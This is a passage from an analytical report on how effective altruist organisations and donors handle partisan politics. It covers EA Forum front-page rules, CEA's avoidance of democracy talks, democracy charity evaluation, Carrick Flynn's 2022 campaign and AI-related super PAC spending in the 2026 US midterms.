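The policy also reserves the right to make exceptions in extreme cases, such as a "Destroy Human Civilization" party whose candidate leads the polls in a country with nuclear weapons. The exception would be hardest to use in the kind of case it was written for. If some members thought a candidate meant to use AI to stay in power forever, his supporters would deny it, and a moderator who put the warning on the front page would be taking a side. Because the forum's owner is a charity, promoting a post about how to stop a candidate could also create legal trouble.

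The policy has changed little since 2020. The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which lists the moderators as of August 2025, has the same categories. It leaves out the exception for extreme cases, but it only summarises the original policy and links to it, so the moderators may not have meant to remove the exception.

A commenter on the policy objected that the movement has no official list of main causes, so nobody can know in advance which connections are too weak. Someone who believes that capitalism is inseparable from cruelty to animals, for example, might see economic policy as central to animal welfare. The commenter also thought the movement had missed a big opportunity by paying so little attention to the 2024 election, and proposed allowing political posts on the front page for a trial period.

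The rule may deter people from publishing posts that it allows. In August 2020 one user was drafting a post about the dangers of counting postal votes slowly, and shelved it on the day the policy came out. The user published it only after Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had written about the election on Facebook. The post accused Republicans of suppressing votes, but much of it was about monitoring local election officials, which the policy might well have allowed. Other writers were less cautious. A July 2024 essay about the destabilisation of the country, listed on the forum's *United States* page, earned 192 points from readers' votes, a high score for the site.

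### The complaint on election day

The most public challenge to the policy came on 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, Rendall (2024) complained that moderators had taken his post off the front page that day. The post compared the two candidates on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people outside the United States, and urged American readers to vote for the one he thought much better. It had 23 points after an hour but got less attention once it was off the front page.

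The site described the Personal Blog category as suitable for several kinds of topics, including those that were difficult to discuss rationally. Rendall thought it would be a serious problem if effective altruists couldn't rationally discuss an election that mattered so much to their causes. JP Addison, one of the moderators, answered by quoting the policy. Rendall had told people how to vote, so the moderators had applied the rule as written, and his disagreement was with the rule itself.

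Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that few topics make otherwise sensible people reason worse than American party politics. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda distinguished between subjects that are difficult to discuss rationally and subjects that are impossible to discuss rationally. He had enjoyed good political conversations with effective altruists, but thought a public website was a bad place for them.

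Another user pointed out that the front page had carried posts about a bitter 2023 dispute over an organisation called Nonlinear, even though that dispute had also absorbed a lot of attention and affected far fewer people than an election. Nanda accepted that this was inconsistent and wanted those posts to be less visible too. A user called Jason defended the difference, arguing that a dispute inside the movement needs the movement's attention, while anyone can find arguments about a presidential candidate elsewhere. He also expected nearly all the political posts to favour one party, which would make it harder to work with the other party if it won.

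James Herbert asked for examples of political discussion that had actually harmed the forum. People mentioned posts attacking members for associating with right-wingers, and a row over controversial speakers at Manifest, a 2024 conference. Herbert thought these were quite different from a comparison of two candidates' policies. Somebody else remembered the forum's political discussions as civil, but suspected the rule was partly why. If so, nobody can tell from the forum's good record whether it still needs the rule. Herbert suggested loosening the rule and tightening it again if the discussions went badly, which would have produced some evidence. The moderators still had the same rule in 2025.

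### Advice for staff and local groups

Earlier in 2024, staff at Effective Ventures, the charity that then hosted CEA, published *Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers interacting with political campaigns*. They thought political work might do an enormous amount of good, so they didn't ask people to avoid it. But they saw the familiar risks of becoming tied to a party and reasoning badly. They also feared that people would suspect effective altruists of mainly wanting power, and that members new to politics would make avoidable mistakes.

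Under this advice, a local group may discuss the parties' policies and records on the movement's main causes, as long as the organisers don't imply that effective altruism supports a particular party. If the group invites politicians, it should invite them from several parties. People who want to campaign should do so away from the group's offices and mailing lists. Saying "I speak only for myself" may not be enough if the speaker has an audience only because of his job.

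Some of the advice is stricter than the IRS's examples suggest is necessary. The staff warned that even a phrase like "holding elected officials accountable" could look partisan and imply disapproval, while the IRS mostly considers context, such as how close an election is. The staff weren't lawyers and said this wasn't legal advice. Still, a group that took the warning literally would struggle to write about AI-enabled authoritarianism, since courts and legislatures exist partly to hold officials accountable.

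### Democracy at the San Francisco conference

The advice left plenty of room to talk about democracy. CEA seems to have allowed less at EA Global, its main conference. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *EA Global* lists the event as taking place in San Francisco from 13 to 15 February 2026. The Toronto landscaper who urged people to set a line in advance had attended, and asked in the same post why the movement's conferences paid so little attention to authoritarianism.

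A commenter answered that CEA had a policy against talks or events on democracy at the conference, and had cited its 501(c)(3) status as the reason. The commenter believed CEA was really afraid of angering the Trump administration. The commenter and some colleagues had organised a separate event on democracy in two weeks, inviting people individually from the attendee list. It was "quite well attended", but the landscaper heard about it only afterwards.

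Other comments were harsher. One called CEA cowardly and not transparent, while recognising that it probably hoped to avoid notice. Another argued that if CEA had given a false reason, it had seriously broken the movement's own norms of honesty. A further comment reported that somebody at CEA, who hadn't directly helped to set the policy, thought it was more likely to have come from "scrambling rather than strategy". The commenter found this puzzling because CEA's position seemed to have changed over time, and guessed that the policy came from something between careful planning and a reflex.

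These are the critics' accounts, and the only account from inside CEA is second-hand. If they are accurate, charity law was a weak reason for the policy. A talk on the independence of the courts that mentions no candidates, given nine months before an election, is clearly legal. The policy was also much stricter than institutional neutrality, because it would have stopped speakers from raising a subject at all.

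CEA had better reasons than the law to avoid such talks. Five months before the conference, Trump had signed the memorandum on charities and political violence, and an investigation can be expensive even for a charity that has done nothing wrong. Organisers can't fully control what a speaker says on stage. Some attendees may have needed visas, and the 2024 advice had told people who needed them to be extremely careful about campaigning. CEA could hardly say publicly that it feared the administration without attracting the attention it wanted to avoid. But it could have said that it had several reasons for deciding against such talks, without claiming that the law required this.

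Jinesis Lab, an AI research lab, organised the *Democracy Defense Breakfast*, an informal meeting alongside EA Global in London in 2026. It invited people who work on elections and civil society to meet people who study how AI could permanently lock in one set of values. Unofficial events like this let interested people find one another, but newcomers who read only the official programme will easily miss them.

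### Effektiv Spenden's democracy fund

German effective altruists were more open about their political concerns. In January 2024 the news organisation Correctiv reported on a secret far-right meeting held the previous November, and more than two million people joined demonstrations against the extreme right. Effektiv Spenden then opened a fund called Defending Democracy. The organisation had already helped launch a charity evaluator for this field, because nobody had systematically compared the available projects. But the evaluator was new, so Effektiv Spenden called the fund a "beta" version and its choices speculative.

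The fund hoped to help people who already wanted to support democracy give their money more effectively. This avoids the question of whether democracy is a better cause than malaria. If a donor was going to give €1,000 to a democracy group anyway, directing him to a better one does more good without taking money from another cause. But if he takes the €1,000 from a malaria charity, the fund has to do at least as much good as that charity, and nobody knew whether it did.

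Effektiv Spenden rated the danger of diverting donations as medium. It told its existing donors to use the fund only for extra money, and promised to close the fund if necessary. It saw little danger that the new cause would weaken the idea of effective giving, because research was fairly clear that working democracies matter for health, peace and economic development. This research gives good reason to care about democracy but doesn't show that a donation can protect it.

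The fund did not list becoming associated with one side of politics among its risks, although staff at Effective Ventures worried about this a great deal. The fund grew out of protests against the extreme right, so people on that side could reasonably think it was aimed at them. Whether they would be correct depends on what it paid for. Working to reduce a party's vote is partisan, but defending the courts against any government can be nonpartisan even if one party dislikes it.

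The main criticism on the forum was about "a huge conflict of interest", not political parties. The commenter who raised it argued that Effektiv Spenden's reputation depends on recommending projects that others have independently checked, and that it was now using that reputation to support its own spin-off. The donation page listed the fund alongside the established options, with a small "beta" label and an explanation that readers had to click to see. The commenter wanted a separate place for the fund, a clear disclaimer and a formal policy on conflicts of interest.

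This was fair. Effektiv Spenden had mentioned its role in launching the evaluator when it announced the fund on the forum, but a donor who went straight to the donation page might never have seen that. People who have helped to start something want it to succeed, and may be slow to close a fund that isn't working. That is a likelier problem than financial gain, which nobody alleged. Effektiv Spenden was still supporting democracy projects in 2026, according to Jinesis Lab, which listed the Effektiv Spenden employee responsible for them among the guests at the London breakfast.

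### Choosing countries and tactics

Power for Democracies, which calls itself nonpartisan, looks for civil society organisations that are good at resisting authoritarian governments and recommends them to donors. Its research director, Samantha Sekar, described its first major project in *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy Charities*.

The researchers first compared countries by their importance, the threat to their democracies, how much outside help could achieve and whether there was a particular opportunity. They used data from V-Dem, the World Bank and Civicus, which monitors civil society, and wrote a profile of each promising country. Experts then narrowed the list using a procedure based on the Delphi method, in which people usually give their opinions separately, see the others' opinions and reconsider. This left Hungary, Turkey, Italy, Indonesia, Poland, Argentina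 and, in a separate category, the United States.

The criteria themselves favour no ideology, though a conservative might notice that Hungary, Italy, Argentina and the United States all had right-wing leaders at the time. The criteria also exclude places where donations would probably be wasted, so a country's absence from the list doesn't mean its government is harmless. But the method relies partly on V-Dem's specialists, and if they share a political bias, it could affect the choice of countries too.

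Meanwhile the researchers quickly reviewed the evidence on about 35 tactics, such as suing governments, investigating corruption and getting people to vote. They scored each one on the quality of the experiments, the theory behind it and whether it would work in the countries they were considering. They then interviewed about five experts for each country and worked out which tactics might counter which threats there. Two researchers independently scored each promising organisation and checked references with its previous funders. Three more people, including the executive director, reviewed the organisations that passed.

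After nine months, Power for Democracies recommended its first groups, which were in Argentina and Turkey and provide legal support or bring lawsuits intended to change how the law works. Sekar doesn't explain why these countries came first, but she does say that litigation was among the tactics with the best evidence, and that Hungary dropped out partway through, when proposed legislation threatened to restrict foreign money for civil society.

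The research found no tactic that reliably protects democracy on a large scale in most countries. It found reasonable evidence for nonviolent resistance, litigation and campaigns for legal and judicial reform, and weaker evidence for training journalists and involving citizens directly in government decisions. Studies of many other tactics measured only short-term effects, such as changes in people's attitudes, and did not show whether democracy became safer.

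The finding on litigation fits Levitsky's view that lawyers and courts did much to protect the 2026 midterms. But lawsuits work only if judges are willing to rule against the government, so they may succeed in one country and fail in another. Nonviolent resistance may work less well once AI can replace soldiers and officials, so evidence from past campaigns is a better guide to defending democracy now than in the future.

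Sekar thought evaluating individual organisations added the most value, because they differed greatly in how well they were run and how convincing their plans were. She left open whether her group's method works better than a donor's own judgement, and the group hadn't yet evaluated the effects of its work. The group can't send money overnight when police raid a journalist's home, but a list of organisations it has already checked could help donors who can. She had discussed these questions with a couple of dozen people at the San Francisco conference, so some attendees were talking about democracy there even if it was missing from the programme.

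Another recommendation, of a group called Freedom2Vote, confused one reader, who asked why anyone trying to resist authoritarianism would raise turnout when people who seldom vote had been some of Trump's strongest supporters. This work can easily become partisan. Helping people to vote is nonpartisan if the helpers don't care whom they vote for, but a funder that supports turnout only where it expects the new voters to oppose a certain politician is in effect campaigning against that politician. Power for Democracies can defend turnout as good for democracy whoever benefits, but then it has to accept that some of its work may help leaders it considers dangerous.

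### Research groups and their funders

80,000 Hours and Forethought are less direct. Their main writing on concentrated power is mostly about roles and invented cases rather than named politicians. Party politics is harder to keep out of career advice. A commenter in the discussion of Rendall's complaint pointed out that 80,000 Hours recommends jobs in government and policy, several of which may require people to choose a party to work for.

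*Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers interacting with political campaigns* interpreted the ban on campaigning as also covering groups funded by American charities, including the charitable arm of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). If that is right, a student group in another country could have to follow American rules because of its funding. The rules still allow grants for research on politics. If hardly any funders make such grants, as the essay on politics as a blind spot claimed, some are probably more cautious than the law requires.

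Funders may have good reasons for this. Coefficient Giving advises a foundation whose founders have publicly opposed Trump, so a grant for a report criticising him could look like part of that opposition, however careful the researchers were. It also has to consider its other grantees, some of whom need to work with the administration. But the movement has few large donors, so if one avoids a subject, researchers may not find funding elsewhere. Power for Democracies has its own network of donors, who joined to support democracy and are less likely to share a large foundation's reasons for caution.

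### Dividing the work

The commenter who helped to organise the unofficial event in San Francisco proposed a way for cautious and political people to coexist. They suggested that effective altruists accept that CEA wants to take very few risks, and build parallel organisations to take the risks that CEA avoids.

Much of this is sensible. CEA serves people who work on malaria, chicken welfare and pandemics, and many of them would gain nothing from a fight with the US government. A separate organisation can choose a legal form that allows campaigning, hire people who understand politics and accept that some officials won't talk to it. If it makes a bad mistake, CEA's conferences and forum can carry on. People who disagree with its politics can decline to support it without leaving the movement.

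But outsiders may not notice the separation. Hegseth mocked effective altruism while punishing Anthropic, a company outside the movement. A political group that shared CEA's donors and recruited from its conferences would be much easier to connect to CEA. CEA would then suffer some of the damage from decisions it hadn't made and couldn't stop. Separating funding and staff and keeping the movement's name off the political group's work would reduce this risk but not remove it.

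The proposal also doesn't solve the problem of honesty. The same commenter warned people not to rely on the movement's public statements to judge how worried its members were about American democracy. If that is good advice, newcomers, donors and the movement's own researchers are working with misleading information. A cautious organisation can withhold its opinion without misleading anyone, as long as it says it is doing so and doesn't invent a reason.

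The proposal also works only if the political organisations exist. Writing about elections and courts takes staff, legal advice and steady funding, whereas a few people put together the San Francisco event in two weeks. If the cautious bodies avoid the subject and nobody pays for the others, most of the movement will say nothing about it. CEA could make that less likely without much difficulty by allowing talks on courts, elections and AI under its existing rules against campaigning, with speakers giving their own views. The separate organisations would then be left with the work a charity can't do, such as supporting candidates.

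## Political donations and election campaigns

Individual effective altruists have spent their own money on political donations and election campaigns for years. The law treats this spending as separate from their charities' work, but outsiders often see the two as connected.

In September 2016 Dustin Moskovitz announced that he and Cari Tuna would give $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump, and he later became one of Joe Biden's biggest donors. They gave as individuals, not through Good Ventures, but the conservative critic James Erwin and the Vox columnist Dylan Matthews both treated the donations as relevant to effective altruism as a whole.

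Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's other very large donor. He gave more than $23 million to Protect Our Future, a political committee for pandemic prevention that spent about $24 million in the 2022 Democratic primaries. After FTX collapsed that November, he told an interviewer that he had given about as much to Republicans but kept it secret because journalists would have reacted badly. Even if this was true, secret donations couldn't give him or the movement a reputation for bipartisanship. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations.

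### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

Much of Bankman-Fried's money supported Carrick Flynn, who had helped found a research centre on AI governance. Flynn ran in 2022 for the Democratic nomination in a new congressional district in Oregon. In the discussion of *EA shouldn’t try to exercise direct political power*, one of his supporters pointed out that Congress had funded almost none of the Biden administration's $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics. Hardly anyone opposed the plan, so a single member who made it a top priority might get it passed.

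Flynn came second of nine candidates, with about 19% of the vote to Andrea Salinas's 38%. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) reported that his campaign and its outside supporters had spent $14 million, or more than $1,200 per vote. The figure for Salinas was about $100 per vote.

Bankman-Fried's money dominated the headlines, according to Stites and Brynelson's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022). Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) reported that Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. Flynn laughed off the idea that someone was buying a congressman, Michigan Public (2022) reported. In the last days of the race, Protect Our Future spent more than $800,000 attacking Salinas, according to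 Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas Despite $13 Million* (2022).

Some effective altruists were encouraged anyway. Daniel_Eth (2022), in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, noticed that Flynn's opponents attacked him over cryptocurrency and inexperience but hardly mentioned effective altruism, though they could have used his veganism and his writing about superintelligence against him. Voters apparently associated Flynn with his donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, but not with the movement. Bankman-Fried had also given a million dollars or more to several candidates with longer political careers, and attacks over cryptocurrency did them little harm.

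Daniel_Eth thought the campaign had made some supporters reason less carefully. A prediction market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each, and people took this to mean the race would be close and a little extra help might decide it. The odds could equally mean that nobody knew who was ahead, and Salinas won by two to one. A commenter on *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated to pandemic prevention*, an appeal for Flynn, also warned that such posts lowered the quality of discussion on the forum.

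Carol Greenough, a local Democratic organiser, told the forum's readers that they didn't know what the campaign had looked like in Oregon. Flynn's advertisements sometimes appeared three times in an hour, yet voters still asked her what he had done. She found fewer than ten contributions to him from Oregonians outside his family and more than 750 to Salinas. She also objected to what she called the committee's false attacks on Salinas, and thought donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas about it. One reader doubted this last point, but people should still have seen from the donation records that Flynn had little local support.

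The money may also have hurt the party it was meant to help. *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6* complained that Salinas's supporters had to spend heavily to answer the advertisements. Salinas then faced a close race against a rich Republican who had praised Trump.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, some candidates had a record on AI. Alex Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to be more open about safety, and Scott Wiener had written a similar law in California. People in AI safety donated to both, and forum posts such as *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* encouraged these donations.

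Two networks of super PACs also fought over AI rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

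The networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, while super PACs on the safety side spent over $19 million for him. Most of the $19 million came from Public First's network, but $2.5 million came from DREAM NYC, a committee backed by AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39% to 35%.

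The effect of the money is hard to judge. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% in November, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have made him better known. They also brought in donors for Leading the Future's opponents. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the network's advocacy group, raised $20 million of its $80 million in the ten days to 30 June.

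The November results looked better for AI safety. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |

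Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, so these figures don't show which network spent its money better. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, and that its Republican candidates did worse than its Democrats. Republicans lost both chambers, so their worse results may have had little to do with AI.

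A winning candidate may also disappoint the people who paid for the advertisements. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation.

### Anthropic's gifts and the people who give them

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action but forbade the group to use it to influence federal elections. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would support candidates, and most of the press assumed the same. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only after Transformer asked whether it was complying with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In July Anthropic (2026) announced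 another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

The restriction makes less difference than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) group like Public First Action can usually spend a little under half its money on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic. Without that money, the group could spend nearly $20 million on elections. If it spends Anthropic's money on public education, it could in principle spend nearly all of the other $40 million on elections and stay within the limit.

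Few outsiders cared about such distinctions. In his victory speech, Lasher promised to take no cues from "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in his race, though OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms and Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts for campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. But OpenAI's employees protested so strongly after Bores lost that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. If a company's staff hold it responsible for its president's private donations, effective altruists can't expect strangers to ignore Moskovitz's donations.

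### Regulating AI and restraining presidents

A candidate who wants to regulate AI may do nothing about authoritarianism, and vice versa. Scott Wiener called for guardrails on AI and also said he would tackle "rising authoritarianism", according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Scott Wiener, ‘lefty Jew’ who said Israel committed genocide, advances in California* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reports that after the election he promised to make sure the rule of law applied to the president. But his opponent Connie Chan, a progressive Democrat endorsed by Nancy Pelosi, would almost certainly have opposed Trump too, so donors who chose Wiener mostly gained a congressman who knows how to write AI laws.

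The same was true in Manhattan. Lasher said less about AI safety than Bores did, but he promised to resist government use of AI for mass surveillance, one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. Someone who feared an AI-enabled dictatorship more than an AI accident might have had little reason to prefer Bores.

Public First also backed Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee, who had opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws. Her opposition is useful to people who want AI regulation, but it doesn't show whether she would limit a Republican president's use of AI.

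AI regulation can strengthen a president. Anthropic wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that could cause catastrophic harm. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the heads of a US agency with that power, and might then use the agency against companies he disliked. A donor worried about both catastrophic harm from AI and abuse of presidential power should ask candidates whether they want a regulator and who would control it.

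### Ozy Brennan's case for donating

In late 2025, Ozy Brennan combined the two causes in *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates*. Brennan argued that Trump had tried to overturn an election he lost and was now filling independent posts with loyalists, prosecuting people who had investigated him and defying courts. In Brennan's view, a US dictatorship would do more damage abroad than one in Brazil or Turkey, because other countries depend on American power, for example to keep shipping lanes open. Brennan also expected Democrats to restore some of the foreign aid that Trump had cut, and didn't trust Trump's administration to regulate AI.

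The most original part of the argument is about small donors. An individual can give a federal candidate at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. Giving the maximum to every candidate Brennan recommended would have cost $64,000, and even Moskovitz couldn't have given them more. These limits prevent a few very rich people from funding the best opportunities themselves, as they can in most of the movement's causes. Money given directly to a campaign also achieves more than money spent by outside groups, because candidates pay less for advertising and can plan how to spend it.

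Brennan recommended Bores and Wiener to people who cared about AI safety, and moderate Democrats in competitive districts to everyone else. Nobody had set up a panel like the one Moss proposed, so Brennan relied on Eric Neyman's analysis for the AI candidates and the journalist Matthew Yglesias's choices for most of the others. The moderates included Ben McAdams of Utah, who became one of the main beneficiaries of the super PAC Leading the Future. Brennan had recommended him for the sake of democracy and foreign aid, while the super PAC wanted an ally against strict AI rules.

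A commenter who supports much of what Trump has done rejected the argument about democracy. Like Chief Justice Roberts, he thought officials should answer to the elected president. He also thought Democrats had started the prosecution of political opponents, and he didn't believe reports of widespread defiance of courts. But he accepted that Trump had attempted a coup and that the prosecutions had damaged democracy. Brennan's case is therefore weaker on the dismissal of officials than on the 2020 election.

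Another reader agreed that electing Democrats was important but asked whether donating to a candidate did more good than donating to an AI safety group or a malaria charity. Brennan hadn't compared them, and admitted that nobody knows how much it costs to change a vote. This is a serious gap for an effective altruist, because Brennan shows that a $7,000 donation to a candidate can be a good way to influence an election, but not that it is among the best uses of the money.

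### Who should keep their money

Brennan told people who could work in the Trump administration not to donate, and to take the job if they could resist abuses from inside. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* sets out similar advice as rules. It recommends giving nothing if the total would be under $500 a year. It advises people seriously considering policy careers and open to working for a Republican administration to usually give nothing, and people who want to be nonpartisan public intellectuals to give to neither party.

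The essay includes a quiz for technical experts who don't plan a policy career, and advises those who score at least 11 points not to donate to Democrats. A security clearance adds four points, and willingness to work for Trump adds three. Someone who gave a Democratic congressional candidate $1,000 last year loses three points. So does someone who is publicly linked to effective altruism and has worked at a closely affiliated organisation known for predicting disaster. If the quiz is roughly right, belonging to the movement can count against someone as much as donating to Democrats, and a person who avoids donations only to look neutral may gain little.

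The essay's scores draw on consultations with about seven policy people, who disagreed with one another, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The general advice is more plausible. The essay treats about 40 as a rough upper limit on how many such experts the government would need while still being picky about whom it hired. On that estimate, a few well-suited people should protect their chances of being hired, and most others needn't worry.

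In the comments on *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, one reader suspected that Republicans would dislike this sort of career calculation more than the donations themselves. Another replied that people who hire for the federal government wouldn't care, and that Republican staff plan their careers just as carefully.

### Open partisans in both parties

Some members of the movement could be openly Democratic and others openly Republican, instead of everyone being asked to stay neutral. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* suggests a similar approach for donors, with each specialising in one party. Both parties would then receive money, and each donor could still get a job with one of them. The essay notes that each donor would miss the chance to fund the other party's best candidates.

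This has advantages over silence. A Republican can tell other Republicans that a president of their own party is going too far without sounding like the opposition. In the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, Republicans found moderately Republican scientists more credible than Democratic ones. Because of the Senate filibuster, new AI laws will also need votes from both parties in most Congresses.

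Effective altruism has very few Republicans. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, people left of centre outnumbered those right of centre by almost 16 to one. Fewer than 100 respondents were right of centre, and some of them probably live outside the United States. If the movement simply encouraged everyone to be open about politics, it would produce a large Democratic group and a tiny Republican one.

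Left-leaning effective altruists could donate to Republicans to balance the movement's donations, and according to the essay, specialising in Republicans is the safer career choice. But a Democrat who gives to Republicans to stay eligible for a job isn't a Republican partisan, and Republicans who found out would have good reason to distrust the next such donor. It would be more honest to work with conservatives who already care about AI and have no connection to effective altruism, as Carson did when he founded Public First with Stewart.

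Agreement on AI safety may also break down when it requires opposing a president. A Republican who wants companies to test their models for dangerous abilities can still think the commander-in-chief should control military AI without interference. Democrats who now demand limits on Trump haven't yet had to apply them to a Democratic president with the same technology. Graham and Svolik found that few voters put democratic principles ahead of their party, and politicians have even more to lose by doing so.

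Donors could at least ask candidates of both parties whether they would vote for a particular safeguard under a president of their own party, such as a rule requiring several officials to approve orders to a large robot force. A promise made before the 2028 election would be more informative than one made afterwards, because neither party yet knows whose president the rule would restrain.
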